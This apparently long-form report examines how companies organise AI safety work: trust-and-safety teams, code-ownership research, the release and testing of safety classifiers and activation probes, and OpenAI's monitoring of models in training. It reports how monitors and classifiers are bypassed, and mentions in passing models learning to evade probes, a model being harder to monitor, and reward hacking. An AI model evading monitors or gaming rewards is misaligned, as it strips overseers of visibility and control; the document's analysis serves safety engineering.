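Interview studies cover people whose disputes never reached a court or a newspaper. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) examined "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. It found that they had to work within their industry's usual assumptions: that talented engineers can judge ethical questions themselves, that technology can solve the problems, and that the market limits what a company can do. An ethics owner who challenges a product's whole business case is arguing against all three.

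Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Most described responsible-AI work that began in response to outside pressure, and many did it on top of a job whose performance targets didn't include it. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the four researchers, later led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which Musk's layoffs eliminated in November 2022.

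Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people with similar jobs. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to quantify ethics where metrics determined rewards. Frequent reorganisations also meant losing contacts and knowledge they relied on. Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. Most had no formal authority, so they had to rely on their own reputation with colleagues, which they could suddenly lose in a reorganisation.

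Samples this small can show how these jobs go wrong but not how often, and frustrated people may be more likely to volunteer. Still, the interviewees worked at many companies, and their complaints about launches, metrics and reorganisations match what happened at Facebook.

### The disputes that leave no record

Almost everything known about these teams comes from leaks, lawsuits and layoffs, which are more likely to expose conflicts than quiet successes. When a trust-and-safety employee talks a product manager out of a bad idea in person, there is no document to uncover later. Even the documents about the teams' defeats include partial successes, such as the 2020 ranking change for political and health posts. The record therefore can't show how often separate teams lose, or whether product teams would have done worse on their own.

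These cases show that separation did not protect safety teams or their authority. Facebook dissolved one team, Meta took the default veto from its reviewers, and X cut its safety engineers along with other staff. At Meta, executives responsible for growth could overrule specialists who had their own managers and data. A company that wants a safeguards team to survive a bad quarter would have to protect the team's authority with something its executives cannot easily change, such as a legal duty or a board's power over appointments and budgets.

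The teams were useful even when they lost. Volichenko's team counted how few teenagers used Take a Break, which a product group judged on time spent in the app had little reason to do. Four years later, the states could present that number to a jury.

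## The case for leaving safety layers with the model builders

Trust-and-safety teams often lost arguments because the people who ran the product could ignore them. A company could respond by giving such teams more protection, or it could stop keeping them separate and make the people who know the system and can change it responsible for its safety too.

In April 2024, Google moved partly towards placing safety work with its model builders. In *Building for our AI future*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected clearer accountability and a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users". The reorganisation as a whole was also meant to simplify decisions and help staff work faster.

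The full case for integration has four premises:

1. The people who build a model know best how it works and how it fails.
2. Many problems are better fixed by training the model than by filtering what it produces.
3. People take less care over safety when it is another team's job.
4. Hand-offs between teams slow repairs and create faults.

The conflict-of-interest argument depends on all its premises being true. But these four reasons support the same conclusion separately, so someone who rejects one may still find the others persuasive.

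### Who knows the system

Engineers who trained a model know things that never get written down, such as which topics had little training data or how they fixed a fault in an earlier version. If a probe starts to flag chemistry homework, they may recognise the cause within an hour, whereas a separate team would have to work it out from the model's behaviour.

Research on ordinary software supports the link between familiarity and quality. *Don't Touch My Code!*, a 2011 paper by Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, examined the binaries (compiled files such as programs and shared libraries) that make up Windows Vista and Windows 7. Binaries with more minor contributors, meaning engineers who had each made less than 5 percent of the changes, had more faults before release and more failures after it.

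Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the analysis on individual source files in four Microsoft products. Files in which nobody had made more than half of the changes averaged about six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner.

The effect may be smaller than that figure suggests. *On the usefulness of ownership metrics in open-source software projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) studied seven projects, with bug fixes identified by hand. It also found a relationship between ownership and bugs, but ownership explained little compared with a module's size, its number of recent changes and its number of developers. Large, frequently changed modules have more bugs and more contributors. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Windows with the Eclipse programming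 tool and the Firefox browser, and found that the strength of the effect depended on how each project organised its development.

Even if fully accepted, these findings support giving each safety layer a steady owner who knows it well, but they don't favour the model builders in particular. The researchers defined an owner as whoever made most of the changes, regardless of department. By that definition, a safeguards engineer who wrote most of a classifier is its strong owner, and a model builder who adjusts it twice a year is a minor contributor.

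Builders know more about the model, and this advantage is largest for probes. But whoever runs a classifier also needs to know how attackers behave, and the investigators who study abuse probably know more about that.

### Changing the model or filtering its answers

Suppose a model gives too much detail when people ask how a poison acts on the body. A classifier can block the answer or send the question to a weaker model, but either way a toxicology student learns less. Further training could teach the model to explain how the poison works and leave out the dose. This fix needs no extra computing per request, and it still works if a product's engineers forget to connect the classifier. With the production safety layers off, OpenAI measured more refusals from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests how much can change inside the model.

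A team that owns both the model and the classifier can also choose which of the two is the better place to fix each problem. With two teams, each might assume that the other has dealt with questions about poison. Or both might deal with them, and harmless users would face two sets of refusals.

Retraining a model is a poor way to make urgent fixes, though, because it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, so the builders have to test the whole model again. Engineers can retrain a classifier without touching the model. A filter is also most useful when it catches what the model's own training missed. If the same people choose the examples for both, a kind of attack they didn't think of will probably get past both.

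Model builders already own the refusals they train into a model, and nobody proposes changing that. If training is often the better remedy, safeguards staff should have more say in what goes into a training run. It doesn't follow that the builders should also own the classifiers, which a company still needs for whatever training fails to fix.

### "Everyone's job"

Elon Musk argued bluntly against safety departments in February 2026, during a wave of departures from xAI. Field (2026) reported in The Verge article *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* that only half of the company's 12 co-founders remained. Musk said some people had left in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

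Former employees gave The Verge a different account. One called safety "a dead org at xAI" (Ha, 2026, *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?*). Another, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The second employee believed that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged".

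Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety", according to *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a news item republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He said Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets in the world without a large independent safety department. He argued that such departments are often "fake" and exist to "assuage the concerns of outsiders", with no real power to improve the product.

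Part of this is right. Meta's executives did overrule their safety specialists, and bank managers may have become less careful about risk once their banks appointed a chief risk officer. A safety department without authority could well be worse than none if it reassures the public and gives engineers an excuse to stop worrying about safety.

The comparison with Tesla and SpaceX is weaker. Both companies answer to outside regulators. SpaceX needs a government licence to launch, and the US road-safety agency can order Tesla to recall cars. Their failures, such as a rocket explosion, also tend to be visible and to hurt the company immediately, which is seldom true of a classifier's misses.

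Code-ownership researchers also warn against something close to "everyone's job". Quality tends to suffer when many people each do a little and nobody is clearly in charge. Microsoft's Office group shows how shared ownership can work. It discouraged engineers from treating code as their own, but made sure that an expert in the area approved each change. Greiler and colleagues found that Office engineers were comfortable with files they knew were shared, but worried about files they were surprised to find several people editing.

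xAI had already had a surprise of that kind. In February 2025 an employee who meant to help changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone, as Nolan reported. If safety is everyone's job, any employee may feel entitled to act on a private idea of what is safe.

xAI had combined safety with model building, at least at the top. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, one of the departing co-founders, had led both research and safety. When he left, the company lost the head of both functions on the same day.

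In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly complained to supervisors that the company was neglecting safety as it developed Grok. He now heads a think tank focused on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). These are one side's claims in a court case, and The Verge's sources were former employees who may have left unhappy. If Kim's account is accurate, he could take his concerns only to the managers whose priorities he was criticising, and a separate reporting line would have given him someone else to tell.

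Musk may object less to outside checks than to internal departments. According to SmokingJoe's *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (2026), a listener's summary on a web forum, Musk said on a podcast in September 2026 that he wanted AI companies to test one another's models. That would leave each company's safety layers with the teams that build its models and move some of the testing to competitors.

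### Approval boards and slow repairs

Suppose a safeguards team can change its classifiers only after a review board's monthly meeting. If a new jailbreak appears the day after a meeting, it works for almost a month. The team also saves up its changes, so 20 go live together. If harmless requests then start to fail, engineers have to work out which of the 20 caused the failures.

DORA, a Google research programme on how companies deliver software, looked for this pattern in ordinary software. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people in the industry about how their organisations make and approve changes. The researchers sorted them into four groups by how often they release software, how quickly a finished change goes live, how fast they recover from incidents and what share of changes fail. The best performers released several times a day and recovered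 in under an hour, and up to 15 percent of their changes failed. The worst released between once a month and once every six months and took between a week and a month to recover, and 46 to 60 percent of their changes failed.

Respondents whose organisations required a senior manager or an outside board to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the worst-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but it did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent and riskier releases. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the best-performing group, so confusion may be part of the problem with approvals.

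Earlier DORA surveys had similar findings. The book *Accelerate* (2018), as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reported that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with the failure rate. The book called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", because it took time without improving stability. DORA's *State of DevOps 2018* found that the worst-performing teams were almost four times as likely as the best to outsource whole functions such as testing or operations. Outsourcing is a sharper separation than a separate department in the same company, but it involves the same sort of hand-off.

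A survey like this can't show that the boards caused the poor performance. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so the failures could have come before the boards and produced much the same results.

### Organisational structure in Windows Vista

Data on real failures would be better evidence than people's descriptions of their employers. *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested whether the organisation chart could predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail. The study covered 3,404 binaries, totalling more than 50 million lines of code, and counted failures in the first six months after release.

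They described each binary with eight measures. Three were the number of engineers who had edited it, the number of those who had since left Microsoft, and the number of edits. A fourth recorded how far down the hierarchy one could go and still find a single manager whose staff had made more than 75 percent of the edits. The remaining four captured how widely the people and their edits were spread across the company. A standard statistical model, logistic regression, turned the measures $X_1$ to $X_8$ into a probability:

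$$P(\text{failure-prone}) = \frac{e^{\,c + a_1X_1 + \dots + a_8X_8}}{1 + e^{\,c + a_1X_1 + \dots + a_8X_8}}$$

For each of 50 random splits, the researchers fitted the constants on two thirds of the binaries and predicted the rest. The model flagged a binary as failure-prone if its predicted probability of being so was above one half. The researchers then compared the results with those of models built on more familiar measures. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that really were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

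| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Data on who had worked on the code predicted failures better than data on the code itself. One explanation is the effort of communication. A binary carried over from an earlier version of Windows had 31 engineers on average, or 465 pairs who might need to talk, and only two of the 31 had worked on the same binary in the previous server version.

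This impressive result isn't quite evidence against separate departments, because the numbers of engineers and edits partly measure how busy a binary was, whichever departments its engineers worked in. Greiler and colleagues later looked at departments more directly, by counting the managers whose staff had edited the code. In groups of related files, the share of minor contributors had a correlation with bugs of 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the product, compared with −0.02 to 0.40 for the number of managers. A clear individual owner seems to have mattered more than having everyone in the same part of the company.

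Physical distance also seems to have mattered little. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Vista components built by engineers at the same site with those built by engineers at different sites, and found little difference in failures after release.

Communication between people whose work is connected may be what matters. A 2006 study by Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Bacchelli's *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, found that development went faster when engineers coordinated with the people whose tasks affected theirs. The people they needed to coordinate with changed often and were frequently on other teams. Merging two departments would therefore remove some hand-offs, but engineers would still have to notice when a change in one place affects another.

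### What carries over to a safety layer

Much of what goes wrong with a safety layer is ordinary software failure, such as crashing, slowing down every answer or loading the wrong settings file. The research probably applies to these faults as well as it does to faults in any other component. Small, frequent releases, automated tests and a reviewer who knows the code should help, and a team that can release a repaired classifier within an hour is much safer than one that has to wait for a board's approval.

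DORA's measures of success are a poor fit for safety layers. DORA counts a change as a failure if it degrades the service and someone has to repair it. If an engineer raises a biology classifier's threshold and dangerous requests start to pass, the service runs perfectly and gets fewer complaints, so the change counts as a success. A stricter threshold that annoys customers might count as a failure, and the team would reverse it. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that the names, definitions and scope of the measures have changed over the years. But the original four measured speed and recovery from faults, and a company that used them to judge its safety layers would gradually loosen those layers.

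People also rarely disagree about whether an ordinary bug should be fixed. When a spreadsheet program crashes, its builders, sellers and users all want it fixed, so the team that knows the code can usually decide how. But people inside a company can disagree about whether a safety layer is too strict, because it sometimes turns away paying customers by design. The research on Windows and on approval boards doesn't help settle that disagreement, since none of it concerned a component meant to restrain the rest of the product.

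DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, makes a similar distinction. It advises leaving the review of individual changes to colleagues who understand them, because people far from a change may not grasp its implications. Boards keep a role in decisions that trade time-to-market against business risk. Under this division, a board would have a role in setting the general rule for how many misses a classifier may allow, and colleagues would review routine retraining that keeps within the rule.

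### Safety engineers who sit with the builders

Companies can try to keep the builders' knowledge without giving the builders all the control. One way is to place safety engineers in the model-building team, where they attend the same meetings and work on the same code, but have the head of safeguards hire them, set their pay and decide on their promotions.

Leaving safety layers with the model builders keeps most of the benefits of integration. For example, engineers who hear in March that the June model will process images differently can collect new examples for the classifier before launch. If a probe fails, the person who can repair it sits near the person who changed the model. The builders also see the safety work every day, so they are less likely to think of it as another department's job.

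The company gives up some technical independence, since an engineer who has worked alongside the builders for a year may come to find their excuses reasonable. The head of safeguards will also see little of the engineers' daily work and may have to ask the builders to assess it, which gives the builders back some influence over the engineers' pay. Moving engineers to a new team every year or two would help with both problems, but each move loses the knowledge that was the reason for placing them there.

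The arrangement also spreads safety engineers thinly. Ten engineers in ten teams may each be the only person nearby who understands classifiers, so no colleague can properly review their changes. They need regular contact with one another. If the builders' manager wants to launch and the safety engineer objects, the disagreement should go to that manager and the engineer's own manager at the same time. Otherwise the engineer faces the same pressure as the rest of the team, despite reporting to someone else.

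### Layers that product teams must use

A central team can instead run the safety layers as a shared service. Each product sends its requests to that service, which runs the input classifier, calls the model, checks the answer and stores the logs. Product teams have no other route to the model, so they can't launch without the layers.

DORA recommends a similar approach to information security, in which companies build the controls into the platform and the development tools so that nobody has to review them by hand before each release. This addresses much of the complaint about approval boards, because a product team that uses the standard layers already has the protection and doesn't need a meeting.

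The service can also let teams choose within limits. DORA describes automatic limits that stop developers from releasing a change that would raise computing costs too far, even when a colleague has approved it. A central team could limit thresholds in the same way. If the permitted range were 0.40 to 0.60, a homework app for children might choose 0.40 and a tool for professional chemists 0.60. The system would reject a threshold of 0.95 no matter how many of the chemistry tool's engineers approved it.

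A central team that runs safety layers as a shared service is the strong owner that the code-ownership studies support. It can protect every product on the day it repairs a classifier, though a bad update can break them all just as quickly. The team will also know each product less well than the people who built it. A classifier tuned on general conversation may do badly on hospital notes or computer logs, and the product team will then ask for an exemption. If there are many such requests, the people reviewing them will become the slow approval board that the service was supposed to replace.

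A central team still depends on the model builders for probes, so the two arrangements can work together. Safety engineers among the builders can make the probes, while the central team runs them and sets the permitted range. Google's changes in 2024 combined elements of both arrangements, since Pichai also moved other responsibility teams into a central Trust and Safety group and was standardising the launch requirements for AI features. If one group makes the probes and another sets the range, a dangerous request could pass because the probe was weak or the range was too loose, and each group would have a reason to blame the other. The company would need to decide beforehand who is responsible for such failures.

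## Releasing a safety layer separately from the model

A separate team gains little from owning a safety layer that can change only when the model does. If major models come about 110 days apart, as in the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite, a gap in the safety layer found at a random time would stay open for 55 days on average. Adjusting a classifier can often close a gap in one to ten days, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The report covers the stricter protections, called ASL-3, that Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

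Whether a safeguards team can work that fast without the model builders depends mostly on what the layer reads.

### From a written policy to live traffic

A new classifier starts with a written policy on how the model may be used. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, for ASL-3, the company's staff sorted uses of its models into those that were prohibited, those that might be acceptable but could also help someone make a weapon, and those that were clearly acceptable. A safeguards team can write such a policy alone, but it needs the model builders' measurements of what the upcoming model can do. Anthropic extended the protections to Opus 4 because the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on weapons-related tests.

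Next the team needs training data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models write many examples based on the written policy, and added large pools of harmless text to limit false positives. The team then fine-tunes an existing model on those examples. At Anthropic that model is usually a small Claude, so even a classifier that reads only text starts as a model the model-building team made.

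Retraining a safety classifier can be very quick. Anthropic tried it on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on variations of the older half and testing on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but putting it into production could take days more. Retraining also raised false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

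The evaluation happens offline, on stored or invented examples. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic ran its candidate classifiers with a candidate version of the model. They blocked 64.6 percent of one public set of questions about dangerous science and 72.3 percent of another. These rates are less concerning than they sound because the people who wrote the sets had left out the most dangerous questions. The classifiers blocked every question from an internal trial about planning an attack, and 99.7 percent of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions.

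For this step, the builders have to hand over the new model before its launch. They also have to lend a version that was never trained to refuse, because Anthropic judges how harmful an answer is by comparing its level of detail with that of an answer from such a model. That version is probably among the most sensitive things the company owns.

When a classifier is updated often, its most thorough test may have been run on a version no longer in use. Anthropic's public challenge used an early version of its classifier. Of 339 people who got past it on a first question about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight questions. But Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives, so they might be easier to get past.

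After the offline tests, the new version can run in shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's second-generation system ran this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 and would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. Shadow deployment gives a good estimate of how many users a classifier will interrupt and what it will cost, but a poor estimate of misses, because they still go unlabelled. The builders need to leave the model unchanged during the test, or at least announce any change, because otherwise the first week's figures and the last week's come from different systems.

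Then the new version goes live for a small share of users. The Frontier Model Forum describes staged releases of this kind for whole models, and teams can release a classifier the same way. How long the stage should last depends partly on how many requests it takes to detect a change in the refusal rate. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day and sends 1 percent of them to the new classifier. At a refusal rate of 0.05 percent, it refuses about 50 requests a day. If the true rate has risen to 0.06 percent, it refuses about 60, but chance alone moves the daily count by about seven. After a week, the total is about 420 instead of 350, and chance variation is about 19, so the increase is clear. A fix for a jailbreak already in circulation can't wait that long, because the other 99 percent of users would still have the old classifier.

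A full release of a safety layer covers every route to the model, including other companies' clouds. Anthropic aims to keep its real-time classifiers the same across all of them. A safety layer can be released without a new model, but new models shouldn't be released unprotected. Before Anthropic launches a new model, puts an existing one into a new kind of product or offers customers a new form of access such as fine-tuning, its Responsible Scaling Officer has to consider whether the safeguards still suffice.

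If the new version of a safety layer causes problems, the team returns to the old one. For a text classifier that can take minutes, but the old version may still have the gap that the new one closed, and someone then has to choose between reopening that gap and accepting too many refusals. A probe is harder to roll back because it works only with the model it was trained on. If the builders withdraw a faulty model, they have to restore the previous model's probe at the same time, so the release system must record which probe belongs to which model. The release system should also never leave the model running without a classifier. Anthropic considers an outage in which the model answers harmful questions somewhat worse than a period when a general-purpose jailbreak is available.

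### What a probe saves

Cunningham and colleagues built four systems in turn, so their results can be used to measure the drawbacks of a layer that doesn't access the model's internals. In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that drew out answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing, relative to the oldest | Serious bypasses found | Real requests refused |
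|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two cheap designs are cascades, in which an inexpensive first stage sees everything and passes a fraction $p$ of it to an expensive second stage. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per request, the average cost is

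$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

With text classifiers at both stages, the first used about a third as much computing as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so $C$ was roughly $0.43\,c_2$. A probe uses almost no computing and passed on 5.5 percent, which lowers $C$ to about $0.055\,c_2$, the same eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues reported. The absolute difference is more modest. If the oldest system added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model, as Anthropic's first classifiers did, the text-only cascade adds between 6 and 7 percent and the one with the probe adds a little under 1 percent. A company could therefore have a safety layer that its model builders can't disturb for about six percent more computing.

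The comparison doesn't establish that the probe made the system harder to bypass. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious bypasses, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. At the single exchange classifier's rate, the chance of one or none would be nearly half. The probe didn't reduce refusals either. Cunningham and colleagues compared their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 percent, and the two designs with neither separate input checks nor a probe refused less than the final one.

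There is better evidence for the probe in tests on about 7,000 stored attack conversations. Its mistakes overlapped less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' mistakes did with each other, and the pair together let through the fewest attacks. So the production system mixes the two scores for each exchange that reaches the second stage:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

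Under this formula, the model builders can change the decisions of a layer they don't own. If a new version of the model raises the probe's scores by 1, every final score rises by 0.55, and the layer refuses more requests although nobody has edited the policy, the text classifier or the threshold. A downward shift would let more requests through without prompting complaints.

The usual remedy is to retrain the probe for each new model version, which the Frontier Model Forum says is often relatively quick. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a survey of recent research posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the network while Google DeepMind's reads one in the middle. Reading fewer layers requires less from the team that builds the model, but in Anthropic's tests it also caught fewer attacks.

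Text classifiers are easier to reuse with a new model. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems that guarded different Claude models and thought the choice of model hardly mattered, because the strength of the classifier largely determines the strength of the whole system. That is reasonable for chat, but a model that works for hours with software tools produces text unlike anything in an older classifier's training data. The safeguards team should therefore test the classifier again when such a model arrives, even if the classifier doesn't need to be rebuilt.

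### Monitoring a model that is still changing

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models is harder to separate from the teams that build them, because much of it covers models in training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), activation classifiers run at every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use progressively more computing to examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The monitoring is meant to catch unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers, from probes to a full investigation, followed by a human response.

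In August, OpenAI required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. Once OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every other use of Astra with tools.

All this monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights) that it monitors. The probes can account for very little of that, so the investigators presumably use most of it. Comparing this figure with Anthropic's 1 percent doesn't show which company is more efficient, because Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow class of dangerous requests from customers, whereas OpenAI's investigators have to follow long sequences of actions and work out what an agent was doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20%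 compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the burden falls on internal research, not on customers, and that the company didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. If a research division's own experiments require a fifth more computing, the division has an obvious interest in how far the monitoring extends.

Training also changes the model's weights continually, so a probe that worked on Monday's version reads slightly different activations by Friday, and there is no finished model on which to run a final test. This affects the text-reading investigators less, but in a cascade they receive only what the probes pass on, so they can't catch what the probes miss. The LessWrong survey mentions a worse possibility, that reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade its probe. Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's work on misuse addresses this.

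Builders can also make a model harder to monitor without intending to. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra performs better than earlier models but is better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI values monitoring of a widely used model mainly for the visibility it gives, according to a passage of the system card quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. A separate monitoring team cannot restore lost readability with a better classifier, so it would want a say in training choices that affect how readable the model is.

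For the most serious alerts, OpenAI's system pages the safety, security and research teams together, so the people who build the models also help respond.

### Twenty-four combinations

Suppose a company has six models in service and four versions of its text classifier: the standard one, a looser one for vetted biologists, last month's version at a cloud partner that hasn't updated yet, and next week's candidate. Any model might be paired with any version, which makes 24 combinations. If each evaluation takes one or two hours, as Anthropic's do, testing them one after another would take 24 to 48 hours. Much of the testing can run in parallel, but people still have to investigate odd results, and each new model adds four more combinations.

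Using probes would make this worse because the company would have to build 24 of them to get the same four versions. With text classifiers, it has to build four classifiers and check 24 combinations.

A fixed interface removes much of the work. The teams agree on the format in which the classifier receives each conversation (for example, the messages in order, who wrote each one and what tools the model called) and the format of the verdict it returns. As long as both teams keep to these formats, the builders can replace a model and the safeguards team can replace a classifier without consulting each other. Each team thoroughly tests its own component against the formats, so $m$ models and $n$ classifier versions need $m + n$ thorough tests instead of $m \times n$, or 10 here instead of 24.

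Testing components separately saves work only if the format captures everything that matters. A new model might put part of its answer in an attached file that the format doesn't mention, and the classifier would never see it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that components which work correctly on their own can still be vulnerable in combination. The company should therefore run a short check on all 24 combinations and save the long tests for the ten components. This scheme doesn't work for activations, because each training run changes their meanings and no agreement between teams can prevent that.

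The short check can come from a shared set of regression tests. The set contains past attacks and harmless requests, and every change has to pass it so that old faults don't return. For a text classifier, the safeguards team can record each model's answers once and score them again whenever the classifier changes, without the builders' help. The builders can run the same tests on a new model before they offer it for launch. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks in much the same way.

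The collection is of little use for testing if its attacks leak into the training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe only on attacks by people whose attempts had never been used in training. In its experiment with rapid retraining, Anthropic split the examples by date, which is closer to real use. Even without leaks, the collection contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, which is one reason to bring in outside testers.

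Supporting fewer models and classifier versions may help as much as either of these remedies. If the company retires two old models and allows only two classifier versions at a time, it has eight combinations left.

### Layers that another organisation makes or runs

Separation is most complete when one organisation builds the safety layer and another builds the model. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter classifier with harm categories that the user can change, and Google's ShieldGemma comes in sizes from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Both have open weights, so anyone can download them and use them with another company's model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on similar terms in October 2025. It takes the operator's written policy and a piece of text as input, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy.

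That design shortens the release sequence because the operator can change the rules without collecting new training data. It also makes careless changes easier, because an edit to the policy text takes effect on the next request, much as an edit to Grok's system prompt did. Each edit therefore needs the same second approval and regression tests as a new classifier.

An operator that runs an open classifier controls nearly all of the eight parts of ownership. It decides what to block, sets the threshold and keeps a version for as long as it likes, and the company that built the main model can't loosen the layer to win back users. The operator can also switch model suppliers and keep its layer. It mostly gives up information. If it reaches the main model through a paid service, it can't read activations and may not see the model's full reasoning. It sees only its own customers' traffic, so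 it can't see an attacker trying the same thing on many other services. It may not learn that the supplier has changed the model until its own false positives jump.

An outside organisation can build probes too, but only for models whose internals it can read, either because the weights are open or the developer grants access. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the research company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, and describes probes trained to detect it. A developer could use such work to get a second opinion on its own probes, but it would have to give the outsiders access again for each new model, which carries a risk of leaks.

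Cloud providers instead run the filter as well as the model, so a customer gets protection without employing anyone who understands classifiers, and the provider can repair a gap for all its customers at once. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised Microsoft employees review some of the content that the automatic system has flagged, which most small customers couldn't afford to do themselves. But the customer must let the provider's employees read some of its users' conversations and must accept the provider's release dates. A filter update can break a pharmacy's chatbot even though the pharmacy changed nothing. This arrangement separates the safety layer from the model's builders only if the provider didn't build the model, so a developer that filters its own model on its own cloud doesn't qualify. Microsoft is a separate company when it filters an OpenAI model, though it has its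 own commercial interest in selling access to that model.

When a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, a cloud company runs the filter and a customer chooses the settings, their contracts have to specify who investigates a harmful answer and who fixes each part of the system.

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has the most control. It can read the activations, choose any classifier, and keep both the model and the classifier at fixed versions until it is ready to test new ones. But it also has to do every step of the release itself, possibly with two engineers who have never seen a real attack.

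## Testing by people who did not build the layer

Each stage of a safety layer's release depends on test results, which are easiest to get from the engineers who built the layer. They have the software set up, know where it struggles and can run a test the same afternoon. But even when they are honest, the layer tends to do better in their tests than against real attackers.

### How honest tests mislead

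Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true miss rate of 10 percent, and test them all on the same 200 harmful prompts. Chance typically moves each version's measured miss rate up or down by about two percentage points. If the versions' misses are independent of each other, the best of the 20 will have a measured rate of about 6 percent. The engineers will naturally choose that version and report 6 percent without cheating, but it will miss 10 percent of new harmful prompts.

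Research on image recognition suggests that this effect can be small. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for a test that researchers had been reusing for years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs that had done best on the old photographs still did best on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder and that years of tuning were not the main cause of the drop. However, their test had thousands of images, and nobody had designed those images to get past the programs.

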